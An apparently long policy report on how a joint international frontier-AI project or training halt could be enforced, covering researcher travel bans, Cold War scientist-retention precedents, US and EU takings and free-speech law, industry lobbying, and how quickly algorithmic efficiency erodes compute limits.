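These restrictions would be harder to justify alongside a joint project than under a halt, because an excluded researcher could be prosecuted for work that a former colleague inside the project was doing legally and for good pay. An independent agency should review outsiders' monitored research, as with training licences.

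### Bans on travel

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone the right to leave any country, including their own. States may restrict this right by law when national security requires it. The United States has ratified the covenant, while China has signed but not ratified it. In 1981 the US Supreme Court let the government revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad.

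The European Court of Human Rights has been less willing to accept a travel ban based only on what someone knows. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006), it ruled for a former aerospace engineer whom Russia had refused a passport because he had once had access to state secrets. The court pointed out that he could have passed on those secrets without leaving the country. That objection is stronger now that researchers can explain a training method in a video call.

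China has already begun to restrict AI researchers' travel. In May 2026, The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported that some leading staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval to go abroad. Officials chose them for their importance to the country, not just their seniority or employer. By September, the requirement also covered the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and the number of people affected is not publicly known. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that China was restricting the right to leave for growing categories of citizens.

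A separate regulation, State Council Order 841, has since 15 September allowed Chinese authorities to stop citizens from leaving the country if they have broken rules on exports or technology transfer and may endanger industrial or technological security. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) says that the order sets no time limit for these bans and that the person may get no warning. But Mondaq's *In-Depth Analysis Of State Council Order No. 841* (2026) explains that someone's occupation or employer is not enough to justify a ban. The approval system for AI staff therefore seems to need another legal basis.

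Chinese immigration officials deny that the order restricts normal travel, according to Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026). The political scientist Chong Ja Ian objects that the authorities can define the offences vaguely and adjust them easily, The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reported. By 6 November, Timewell (2026), a Japanese company, had found no reported case of anyone losing the right to travel under the technology rule. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes a proposal to add 23 AI technologies to the export-control list, which could soon bring more researchers under the rule.

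There is no public evidence on whether the Chinese restrictions have reduced leaks. The Straits Times warns that they may push ambitious engineers to go abroad earlier in their careers, before the government considers them important enough to stop. A joint project that planned travel bans would have the same problem during its negotiations, when its members' best researchers could still leave freely.

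### The centre that paid Soviet weapons scientists

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that its weapons scientists would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow, and the agreement took effect provisionally in March 1994, according to NTI's *International Science and Technology Center (ISTC)*. The centre paid scientists to do civilian research, mostly at their own institutes. ISTC's *Fact Sheet* lists more than 76,000 recipients by December 2017 and $569.4 million in research grants, an average of about $7,500 per recipient.

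The best evidence that such payments helped is Ball and Gerber's survey of 602 Russian physicists, chemists and biologists, *Russian Scientists and Rogue States*. About a fifth said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. Western assistance significantly reduced this willingness, while Russian grants did not. The survey measured only what scientists said they would consider, and few may ever have received such an offer. Those who won Western grants may also have already been less inclined to go.

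About 300 former employees of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, emigrated to the United States, Europe and elsewhere, but *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, found no count of those who moved to countries of concern. It also reports that Igor Domaradskij, a former laboratory director who was desperate for work, offered his services to the Chinese embassy in Moscow in 1992.

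Auditors found gaps in the payment programmes. In 1995 the US General Accounting Office (GAO) said ISTC had started well but noted that its grants often covered only part of a scientist's time. Recipients could therefore spend the rest of the week working on weapons at the same institute, according to the National Academies. In 2000, American-funded projects employed about 6,500 of an estimated 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists. A separate Energy Department programme paid some people who were too young to have worked on Soviet weapons, according to Digges (2008).

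Scientists could also spread their knowledge without emigrating. Parrish and Robinson (2000) were more worried about foreigners who came to Russia to study. In 1998 the Russian government closed a training programme for Iranian students at a technical university in St Petersburg. The National Academies add that one or two spies like Fuchs could do great damage, and that ISTC could not stop them.

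The centre also depended on the host country's goodwill. Russia eventually withdrew, and the headquarters moved to Kazakhstan. WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* links the withdrawal to Russian scientists' loss of political influence.

### What would persuade researchers to stay

A few thousand dollars mattered to a Russian physicist whose salary no longer supported a family, but would not matter to a frontier AI researcher. Paying 5,000 people $1 million a year each would cost $5 billion, a little less than Abecassis and colleagues project for a leading cluster of chips in 2026. Governments that can afford a joint project could afford this for a year or two. They could spend much less by concentrating on the few hundred people who matter most.

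Many researchers would want interesting work as well as money. The project could hire some of them, and others could work on safety research. In one version of MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues would let outside researchers use shared computing power remotely, monitored by the project, to study problems such as how models work internally and how to give them human values. This research would need supervision too, because Hausenloy and colleagues warn that methods invented for safer models could make today's largest ones much more capable.

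Lost shares would be the most expensive thing to replace. If employees owned a tenth of Anthropic, their shares would have been worth almost $100 billion at its May 2026 valuation. Governments are unlikely to pay that in cash, but they could offer part of it as equity in the project, which Forethought proposes to sell to individuals. Researchers could receive the shares over five years, as long as they didn't work for an unapproved frontier laboratory. The project could then withhold the remaining shares from anyone who broke the agreement, even if they lived outside the jurisdiction of its members' courts.

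The conditions should not stop researchers from voicing criticism or reporting dangers. In 2024, after a public outcry, OpenAI abandoned agreements that threatened departing employees with the loss of shares if they disparaged the company.

Pay and good jobs should come first, because they give researchers a reason to cooperate and need less policing than restrictions do. It would also be reasonable to require the few hundred most important researchers to accept a paid waiting period and a ban on joining listed foreign laboratories. Travel bans would do far more harm to people who had done nothing wrong, and they wouldn't stop a determined spy.

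### Researchers the project won't clear

The project would never hire some of the best people because of their nationality. Belfield's partnership would exclude Chinese participants, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that even MAGIC may have to recruit more selectively for security. This could affect many researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that in 2022, people with first degrees from China made up 38 per cent of leading AI researchers at American institutions, slightly more than those educated in the United States, though some of them have since become American citizens.

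American immigration law would make the problem worse. Someone on an H-1B visa, the usual permit for foreign specialists, who loses a job normally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor or leave the country. A sudden wind-down could force out the people the project least wanted to see working abroad. Export rules might also keep them from moving to another team at the same company if that team's work involved controlled technology.

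The United States has made the mistake of shutting out skilled scientists before. In 1950 it took away the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born rocket scientist in California, on suspicion of communist sympathies. It kept him in the country for five years and then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. British scientists had helped to build the first atomic bomb, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut Britain off from further American nuclear work, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952.

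Governments could avoid some of this by giving these researchers residence permits that didn't depend on an employer, along with the same paid waiting period as everyone else. They could also fund safety research and specialised AI work that required no clearance. Some people would still choose to go home, and the right to leave protects foreigners as well as citizens. A Chinese researcher who went home might need Beijing's approval to travel abroad again, so the project could lose that person permanently.

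## How could excluded companies and their investors resist?

Researchers who lose their jobs at an excluded company can look for new ones, but its shareholders can't easily recover their investment. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. They were paying mostly for models it had not yet built, because rivals overtake each new model within months. If a training ban halved that value, the owners would lose about $480 billion. A campaign that made the ban one percentage point less likely would be worth almost $5 billion to them, about four times the projected cost of a leading training run in 2026.

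### The stock market as protection

Belfield thinks the stock market would discourage an American government from taking AI away from private companies. He wrote in 2024 that technology companies made up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, and that much of this value depended on their prospects in AI. Executives also receive much of their pay in shares. He concludes that no American government would want to cause the crash that might follow if these companies couldn't profit from frontier AI. Buying the companies at the market price would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition.

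This argument works best against a plan that shuts out the whole industry. A joint project would still hire a contractor and buy enormous numbers of chips, so Nvidia's shares and the contractor's might rise while an excluded company's fell. Some large investors would also own part of both the contractor and an excluded company. Amazon and Google both hold shares in Anthropic, for example, and Google might win the contract itself. An excluded company therefore couldn't count on all its shareholders to oppose the plan.

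### When a government has to pay

In the United States, the companies' most obvious lawsuit would rely on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Courts are much stricter when the government takes possession of property than when it limits how the owner can use it. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado*, Hodges and La Fetra (2025) quote a 2021 Supreme Court decision that makes this distinction the essential question, regardless of whether the government acts by statute, regulation or decree.

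A government that seized a company's chips or shares would almost certainly have to pay for them. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, makes this argument against Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to take half the stock of major AI companies, noting that seizing half of someone's house is still a taking. The argument applies less clearly to a training ban, which would leave the chips and shares with their owners.

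Owners seldom win compensation when a government limits how they may use their property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer convicted under the state's ban on alcohol argued that the ban had taken his property without compensation. His brewery had been worth $10,000 and was worth at most $2,500 for any other purpose. The Supreme Court held that Kansas owed him nothing, because a state may forbid a use of property that it considers harmful. *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) made an exception for regulations that destroy all the economic value of land. The case concerned a developer who had paid $975,000 for two beachfront lots before a new law barred him from building on them. The court added that owners of other kinds of property should expect that new rules might make their property worthless.

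If some value remains, courts use the test from *Penn Central* (1978), which arose after New York City refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset reasonable expectations behind the investment, and whether the government's action resembled an ordinary seizure. The railway company lost, partly because it could still earn money from the station.

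An excluded developer's chips would probably fail both tests. A company with 290,000 H100s could still use them to serve customers or rent them out. The chips might gain value if new ones went only to the project. The company could argue that it had bought them for training before anyone proposed a ban. But Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in 2023 that powerful AI systems should need a licence, which the government could take away. That testimony would weaken any claim by OpenAI that it had never expected such a rule.

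### Weights and trade secrets

Model weights would give the companies a better case. Musser's *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (2026) explains that trade-secret law is often the only legal protection for weights, because copyright requires a human author. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under the Fifth Amendment. The government had promised to keep a pesticide company's test data secret, so it had to compensate the company if it used the data to approve competitors' products.

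A ban on new training would leave the old weights secret and usable. Miotti's treaty would also forbid companies to possess models above its ceiling, which would destroy those models' entire value. Even then, courts might not apply the *Lucas* rule, since it may cover only land. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, two appeal judges struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their ingredients, but they disagreed on this point. One considered the disclosure a total loss of property, while the other relied on *Penn Central*.

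Licensing could also expose secrets, since inspectors might see a developer's training code. If the project itself issued the licences, as under Forethought's draft treaty, it might learn an applicant's method and use it to improve its own model. That would resemble *Monsanto*, particularly if the project had promised confidentiality. The licensing agency should therefore be forbidden to share applicants' methods with the project's developers.

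Musser recommends giving companies a way to claim compensation through arbitration. The Massachusetts law had no such procedure, which was part of why the whole statute was struck down. The Supreme Court accepted the pesticide law's arbitration system. Musser also warns that there is little case law. Marien (2025) argues that the government owes no compensation for banning foreign services such as TikTok, but likewise finds little guidance on how *Penn Central* applies to intangible property or national security.

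### The gold mines of 1942

The closest American precedent for a training ban involves gold mines. In 1941 the United States was short of copper and the machinery to mine it, so the government gave producers of important metals priority for equipment and put gold mines last. By March 1942, according to the Supreme Court, the gold mines in the case could use only the machinery and supplies they already had.

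Copper mines were also losing workers to the army and to better-paid war industries. On 8 October 1942 the War Production Board issued Order L-208, which gave most gold mines seven days to stop new development and 60 days to stop all mining. They could do only the work needed to keep the mines safe and maintain the equipment. Small mines were exempt, and owners could appeal. Anyone who wilfully broke the order risked a fine or prison.

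The order produced few copper miners. The Court of Claims' *Central Eureka Mining Co. v. United States* (1956) reports that the board's own mining division had warned that the gold mines employed fewer suitable men than the army believed. Some of the miners were elderly or owned homes nearby, and no agency could compel them to move. No more than 100 gold miners took jobs in other mines and stayed a year or more. The board nevertheless kept the gold mines closed until June 1945.

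The owners demanded compensation for losing the right to mine. The Court of Claims agreed with six of the companies, finding that the board had closed the mines to free their workers, not to save materials. It rejected the claims of three others because they had not shown that they had enough supplies to keep operating even if the order had not been issued. The government estimated that it might have to pay $30 million to $60 million.

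In 1958 the Supreme Court reversed the decision and awarded the owners nothing. The government had not occupied the mines, used their equipment or ordered anyone to sell it. The court considered the order a reasonable, temporary wartime measure, sufficiently justified by officials' hope that some miners would move to other work, and it treated the owners' losses as a side effect of lawful regulation.

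Justice Harlan dissented. He said L-208 was the only Second World War order that expressly made a lawful, productive industry shut down at severe economic cost. In his view, the government had got everything it wanted by closing the mines completely and releasing their miners, so whether it had also taken physical possession was only a formality. Justice Frankfurter would have sent the case back to decide first whether Congress had already promised the owners compensation in a 1952 law.

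A government defending a training ban would rely heavily on this case. It could shut down frontier training to free chips and researchers for the joint project and still argue that it had taken neither. If it cut off a company's chips first and imposed the ban later, the company might also lose as the three mining companies did, because it couldn't prove that it would have kept training.

Excluded companies could argue that their situation differs from that of the gold mines in two ways. The mines reopened after less than three years, while a training ban might have no end date. The government also didn't mine gold itself during the closure, whereas a joint project would do the work it had forbidden, sell the results and pay its member governments a share of the profits. That looks more like taking over a business than preventing a harm, but the argument probably wouldn't be enough to win.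 The government could reply that it had banned unsupervised training, not frontier AI as such.

Even a successful claim would bring money rather than permission to train. The money would also come late. The first gold-mine lawsuit began in 1950, and the Supreme Court ruled eight years later. Foreign investors might also bring claims under investment treaties, but these normally end in compensation too.

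### How EU law compares

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights draws much the same line as American law. Article 17 requires fair compensation when a government deprives people of their property, but lets governments regulate its use in the general interest. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), fish farmers in Scotland sought compensation after officials ordered them to destroy or slaughter diseased stock. The Court of Justice held that EU law did not require compensation, because the measures served a legitimate purpose and were proportionate. An excluded European company would have trouble showing that it was owed compensation for idle chips when the farmers were owed none under EU law for their fish. It could still argue that a complete ban was disproportionate if strict licensing would work as well.

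### Free speech

Companies would have a better chance of stopping a rule altogether if they could show that it restricted speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train models, because people write, read and discuss them. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and think weights are probably not protected, because people don't use billions of numbers to explain ideas.

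The main precedent for treating software as speech is *Bernstein*, a 1990s case in which an academic needed a government licence to publish an encryption program. The courts sided with him, but the decision does not bind later courts, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether software is speech. MIRI's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes its analysis as a starting point on a subject outside its team's expertise. Aaron Scher, one of the paper's two authors, also worked on the MIRI halt agreement.

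A compute threshold should be fairly easy to defend against a free-speech challenge, because it limits the amount of calculation regardless of what the resulting model can write. Courts normally allow such neutral rules if they are substantially related to an important public interest. A rule that depends on what a model can write, such as instructions for a biological weapon, could face a stricter test. The government would then have to show a compelling interest and restrict no more speech than necessary.

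Mark and Scher think the government could meet that test for some dangerous models. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two groups designated as terrorist. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. In 2025 the court also unanimously rejected TikTok's free-speech challenge to a law requiring its Chinese owner to sell it. Both decisions suggest that American courts defer considerably to the government on national security.

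If courts treated releasing a model as speech, a licensing system would need clear criteria, prompt decisions and access to a court. The government would also have to justify each refusal. Forethought's draft has neither clear criteria nor a procedure for appeals. An excluded company could therefore challenge the licensing system in court even if the underlying limit was lawful.

Restrictions on research would be the easiest to challenge in court. An order not to publish is a prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. The government lost when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the standard from that case, the government must show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In *The Progressive*, a judge did find an article about the hydrogen bomb dangerous enough to block,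 but Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would suffice. The publication ban in Scher and colleagues' draft would therefore be much more vulnerable than its ceiling on compute.

### Who has the authority?

A company could also argue that even if a ban were constitutional, the wrong part of government had imposed it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great political or economic importance. In *Loper Bright* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to an agency's interpretation of its own powers. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing frontier AI would be a major question, and they find no existing agency with the authority to do it.

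The president might try to use the Defense Production Act instead. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it might allow the government to monopolise chips. Mark and Scher accept that chips could count as scarce materials, but they think the act wouldn't support restrictions on releasing weights or publishing research, because it exists to secure supplies for defence. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills without Congress's approval to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court made him give them back within two months. An excluded company could hope for an equally quick result if the president ordered a ban without a clear law behind it.

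Congress could remove this objection by passing a law, but the agency would still need to write rules. Mark and Scher describe a White House review of up to 90 days, a public comment period of 30 to 60 days and a second review of up to 90 days. These steps could take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rules and answer the comments. A company with 290,000 H100s could complete two 10^27 FLOP training runs in that time. Congress could shorten the process, and rules about military or foreign affairs may be exempt from public comment. Unless the government arranged this beforehand, the companies would gain a useful delay even without winning a case.

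### Lobbying and campaign money

Companies have already fought hard over much milder AI laws. In 2025 several large developers and investors supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws. Meta, one of the biggest spenders, paid about $13.8 million for federal lobbying on all subjects in the first half of that year. The House passed the proposal as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. The industry was not united, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the proposal.

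The companies did better in New York. The state's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, requiring frontier developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The companies' money and access may have helped to weaken the law, though they didn't stop it.

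Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group, Public First Action. These sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions that a ban could cost a leading developer. An excluded company would have reason to spend far more, especially if it expected the project to be permanent.

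If the project required a treaty, opponents could block it by persuading 34 of the 100 senators, because the US Constitution requires a two-thirds Senate majority for treaties. The president could instead ask both houses of Congress to pass an ordinary law, which would need a smaller majority but give opponents two chambers to lobby.

The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea shows how long such a fight can last. It created an international authority that would license private mining of the deep seabed and run its own mining enterprise. Private companies would have had to share technology with this competitor. American mining companies objected, and President Reagan refused to sign. In 1994 other governments dropped compulsory technology transfer and limits on production, but the US Senate still hasn't approved the convention. Excluded AI companies could make a similar complaint about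 a project that licensed them and also competed with them.

The excluded companies would also appeal to rivalry with China, though this argument is weaker against a joint project than against a halt. Forethought recommends its project to the United States partly as a way to keep the country's lead. The companies would therefore have to argue that several competing laboratories would advance faster than one official project. Belfield partly supports this, accepting that a partnership would be more bureaucratic and might impose a single approach.

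### Companies that say they want to slow down

Some developers comply with rules that others challenge in court. When California required developers to publish summaries of their training data, Elon Musk's xAI sued. According to LawAI, xAI claimed that the law took its trade secrets, forced it to speak and was too vague, while Anthropic and OpenAI published their summaries. In March 2026 a federal court refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that publishing such general information would threaten any trade secret. xAI appealed.

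Leading developers have also supported stricter measures, so they would not necessarily oppose every limit. Anthropic endorsed California's 2025 law on safety reports from frontier developers, and in September 2026 Amodei published an essay in favour of pacing frontier development. OpenAI paused some of its training twice that year.

A company could sincerely support a shared slowdown and still fight its exclusion from a joint project, because exclusion is a much greater sacrifice. In a shared slowdown, the company's rivals stop too, so it keeps its place in the market. If the project chooses a rival, the company stops while that rival continues with public money.

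In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI first. This is close to accepting exclusion. The promise might apply, for example, if the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge whether the project qualified, and the details would depend on an agreement at the time. Such commitments can also change easily, as Anthropic showed when it withdrew its own promise to pause.

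Distrust between the companies would make acceptance harder still. OpenAI's founders worried about Google's dominance, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Musk started xAI after falling out with OpenAI. In March 2023, Musk signed a public letter calling for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models, and registered xAI the same month. People who started a company because they didn't trust a rival with AGI would probably resist handing the work to that rival. They might accept a contractor whose safety work outsiders could check, or a project that employed staff from several companies.

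### Buying consent

Belfield wants companies to join willingly, partly to avoid long lawsuits. His partnership would grow in stages and bring in the remaining private projects only if the earlier stages went well. Companies could negotiate terms before joining, complain while they were members and leave if dissatisfied. This gradual approach would make a sudden loss of value less likely, but would also give opponents several chances to stop the project.

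Belfield's plan to pass the project's used chips on to licensed companies would be a cheap way to reduce opposition. The companies could use the chips to serve customers and train smaller models, which would protect much of their present income. But the plan would do little for shareholders who had invested because they expected the companies to develop frontier models. Chipmakers would be easier to satisfy. Forethought argues that they would lose nothing by refusing to supply some countries if the project greatly increased total demand.

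Forethought's offer of equity is less generous than it sounds, because companies would have to buy the shares. Suppose a company held 5 per cent of a project that paid out $100 billion a year. It would receive $5 billion a year, and if investors valued the stake at twenty times that income, it would be worth $100 billion. That is about a tenth of Anthropic's valuation in May 2026, before subtracting what the company had paid for the shares. Free shares in return for a promise not to sue would be a real inducement, but they would reduce the member governments' share of the profits.

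Subcontracts could satisfy companies that want to keep working at the frontier. In the F-35 programme, on which Belfield bases his partnership, McDonnell Douglas lost its place in the competition to design the aircraft in 1996. Two of its partners, Northrop Grumman and British Aerospace, then joined Lockheed's team, which later won. A losing AI developer could likewise run safety tests, build part of the training data or take over post-training. It would have to accept the project's security rules, and it would no longer count as an excluded developer.

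Governments should settle the losers' compensation before choosing the winner. Suppose three equally strong companies compete for a contract worth $300 billion to the winner. Each can expect $100 billion on average, but two of them will get nothing. If all three agree beforehand that the winner will pay each loser $75 billion, the winner keeps $150 billion and the average stays the same. Each company would have good reason to accept, because it would no longer risk ending up with nothing. Without an agreement in place when the project announced its choice, the losers would have strong reason to sue, and the winner would no longer have a reason to offer them compensation.

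The government should write these payments into the competition's rules, since a private deal between the companies might break antitrust law. The payments wouldn't secure everyone's consent, because a company with no realistic chance of winning would want more than the others were willing to pay, and some founders would refuse any price. But the companies with the most money to spend on resistance are also the most likely contractors, so an agreement among three or four of them would remove much of the opposition.

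## How capable could outside developers become under a compute limit?

Excluded companies' models would keep improving under a limit on training compute, because developers keep finding better algorithms and data. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP next year should be more capable than one trained with the same compute today. Scher and colleagues expect the same under the ceiling they propose. How long a limit stays useful therefore depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows.

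A simple model shows the effect. Let C be the limit and g the factor by which efficiency grows each year. After t years,

effective compute = C × g^t

Effective compute is the compute the company would have needed to train an equally good model with the methods it had when the limit began. If training efficiency triples every year, a 10^24 FLOP run has an effective compute of 3 × 10^24 FLOP after one year, 9 × 10^24 after two years, and 10^26 after 4.2 years.

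### Where the growth rates come from

The threefold figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024). *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared how well about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 predicted the next word in standard texts. The compute needed for a given accuracy halved roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, so it leaves out gains from post-training.

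*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 38 tests into one scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It assumes that a model's score is k × ln(training compute) + b, where b is the quality of the model's methods. It estimates k at 0.168 by comparing models within each generation of Meta's Llama, which differ in size but share the same methods. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell about sixfold each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). But the estimate of k is based on only 12 Llama models, and the plausible range for the yearly reduction in compute is from none to fiftyfold.

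The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses a more direct method. For each of several scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, it tracks the smallest amount of compute anyone had used to reach that score, and measures how fast this minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. Results for single scores range from twofold to 30,000-fold. The author's overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and 200-fold.

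These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The two by Ho and colleagues are meant to isolate better methods, and the later one excludes models known to be distilled. The MIRI study measures how little compute a follower needs to repeat earlier results, including by distillation. It also counts reasoning models, which do more computation when they answer. A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that newer models are also more likely to have been tuned to the tests or to have seen the questions in training. The author accepted these as important limitations.

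Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews all three and estimates tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Source | Years until a 10^24 run matches an unimproved 10^26 run | Years until it matches an unimproved 10^27 run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 2.6 | 3.9 |
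| 10 times | Epoch AI | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 16 times | MIRI, median | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 | 1.7 |

In September 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored just under 66 on the index after about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. The MIRI study also predicted that a year later, someone would reach 65 with a twentieth of that compute. That date has passed, but Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index, so its current scores can't show whether the prediction was right.

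### Would efficiency grow as fast under a limit?

All these rates come from years in which developers were also using more and more compute. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) suggest that much of the measured progress depended on this growth in compute. They trained small models with and without various innovations and extrapolated the results to larger ones. At the compute levels of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency since 2012. Almost all of it came from switching to the transformer design and from better balancing model size and the amount of training data, two changes that help more as training runs get larger. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might have been only twentyfold.

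A company held to a fixed compute limit would benefit only once from an improvement that works better at larger scales. It would then need a new discovery to make further progress, while a company that kept scaling up would gain more from the same improvement every year. Improvements that worked equally well at every scale raised efficiency by a factor of just 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9 per cent a year. At that rate, it would take more than fifty years of improvements before a 10^24 FLOP training run could match a 10^26 FLOP run without them.

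That estimate is much too slow to be realistic. Gundlach and colleagues did not test better training data or post-training, and their largest model had 29 million weights. Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated across five orders of magnitude. It also notes that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which it attributes mainly to better data. Gundlach and colleagues found their large gains at about 10^22 FLOP, so scale matters less to companies training at 10^24 than to hobbyists. The study is a good reason to expect growth to slow under a limit, but not to stop.

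Outsiders might also lack the compute to discover new methods. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team found that the largest past advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. But a limit on the size of each run doesn't restrict the number of runs. A company with 290,000 H100s could complete a thousand separate 10^24 FLOP runs in 100 days, while a start-up with 290 could complete three or four a year. The large company could therefore test its ideas thoroughly at the only scale it was allowed to use. It would be short of experiments only if governments also took away its chips, or if inspectors had to approve every run, as Scher and colleagues propose for runs above 10^22 FLOP.

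### How much depends on copying the frontier

Two Alibaba models show how quickly a compute limit can lose its effect. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have prohibited Qwen2.5-72B, which took nearly 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. About seven and a half months later, Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B, which performed better and took roughly a tenth as much compute to train, so the limit would have allowed it. But Alibaba trained it partly on the outputs of larger Qwen3 models that the limit would also have prohibited.

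The catch-up rates of 16 and 60 apply only while outsiders have a better model to copy. If the project kept its newest models secret, outsiders would eventually run out of better models to copy, and their progress would slow towards the rate of their own research.

A joint project would find it harder to withhold the fact that a certain ability is possible. As soon as it announced a result, outside developers would know that trying to match it was worth the effort, even if they had to work out the method themselves.

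Subtracting one published estimate from another can't isolate the effect of copying. In 2025, Ho and colleagues applied a method much like MIRI's and got a central figure of about ten, with distilled models included. That is closer to their own estimate of six than to 60.

### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Pilz, Heim and Brown, distinguishes two effects of better methods. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that every developer can do more with the compute it already has, including the leader, who reaches new capabilities first.

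Suppose the project trains with 10^27 FLOP and outsiders with 10^24, and both become six times more efficient every year. The outsiders reach the project's starting point after 3.9 years, but by then the project has improved by the same factor and still has a thousand times more effective compute. On Ho and colleagues' 2025 scale, that gap corresponds to about 1.2 points, slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

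In practice, the project would also buy more chips. Ho and colleagues estimate that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, and that better methods alone would have provided about 0.3 of those points. They also found that scores track the length of tasks models can complete. If that relationship held, task length would roughly triple each year for a developer with fixed compute and grow more than sevenfold at the frontier. Outsiders would fall further behind the project while becoming much more capable than they are today.

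Innovations that improve efficiency more at larger scales would widen the gap further. In one of Gundlach and colleagues' comparisons, cited by Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the next such innovation didn't help below 10^26 FLOP, only the project could benefit from it.

### More computation after training

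A company that can't train a larger model can let a smaller one work longer on each problem. Ho and Berg (2025) estimated that the shift to reasoning models improved results on science and mathematics tests about as much as ten times more pre-training compute would have. At sixfold annual growth, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of ordinary progress. The gain doesn't recur every year, and nearly all leading developers already have most of it. The faster growth rates also include it, so adding it to them would count it twice.

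The drawback is that Qwen3-30B-A3B is more expensive to run than the much larger model it surpassed. It costs about as much per token but uses many more tokens for each answer. The MIRI study argues that this matters little for dangerous uses, and cites a paper in which an AI system developed working software exploits for about $24 each. The commenter replied that running costs do matter for the most demanding work that AI can usefully do today. They can both be right, because an attacker may need only one success, while an excluded company with a million customers pays for every answer.

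### Training spread over many sites

A training run over the limit would still be illegal if it were split between several sites, because the limit applies to the run's total compute. Splitting it could make it harder to find, though, especially if each site had no more than 16 H100s, the number that Scher and colleagues would leave unregistered. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take about 180 sites of that size and about $90 million worth of chips.

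Training over ordinary internet connections already works on a smaller scale. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. That took 6 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, less than a hundredth of the compute in the secret run imagined here. Each site normally has to hold the whole model, and standard training methods need roughly 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a site with sixteen H100s could handle at most about 80 billion weights. The company attempting the secret run would also have to trust the staff at 180 sites not to report it.

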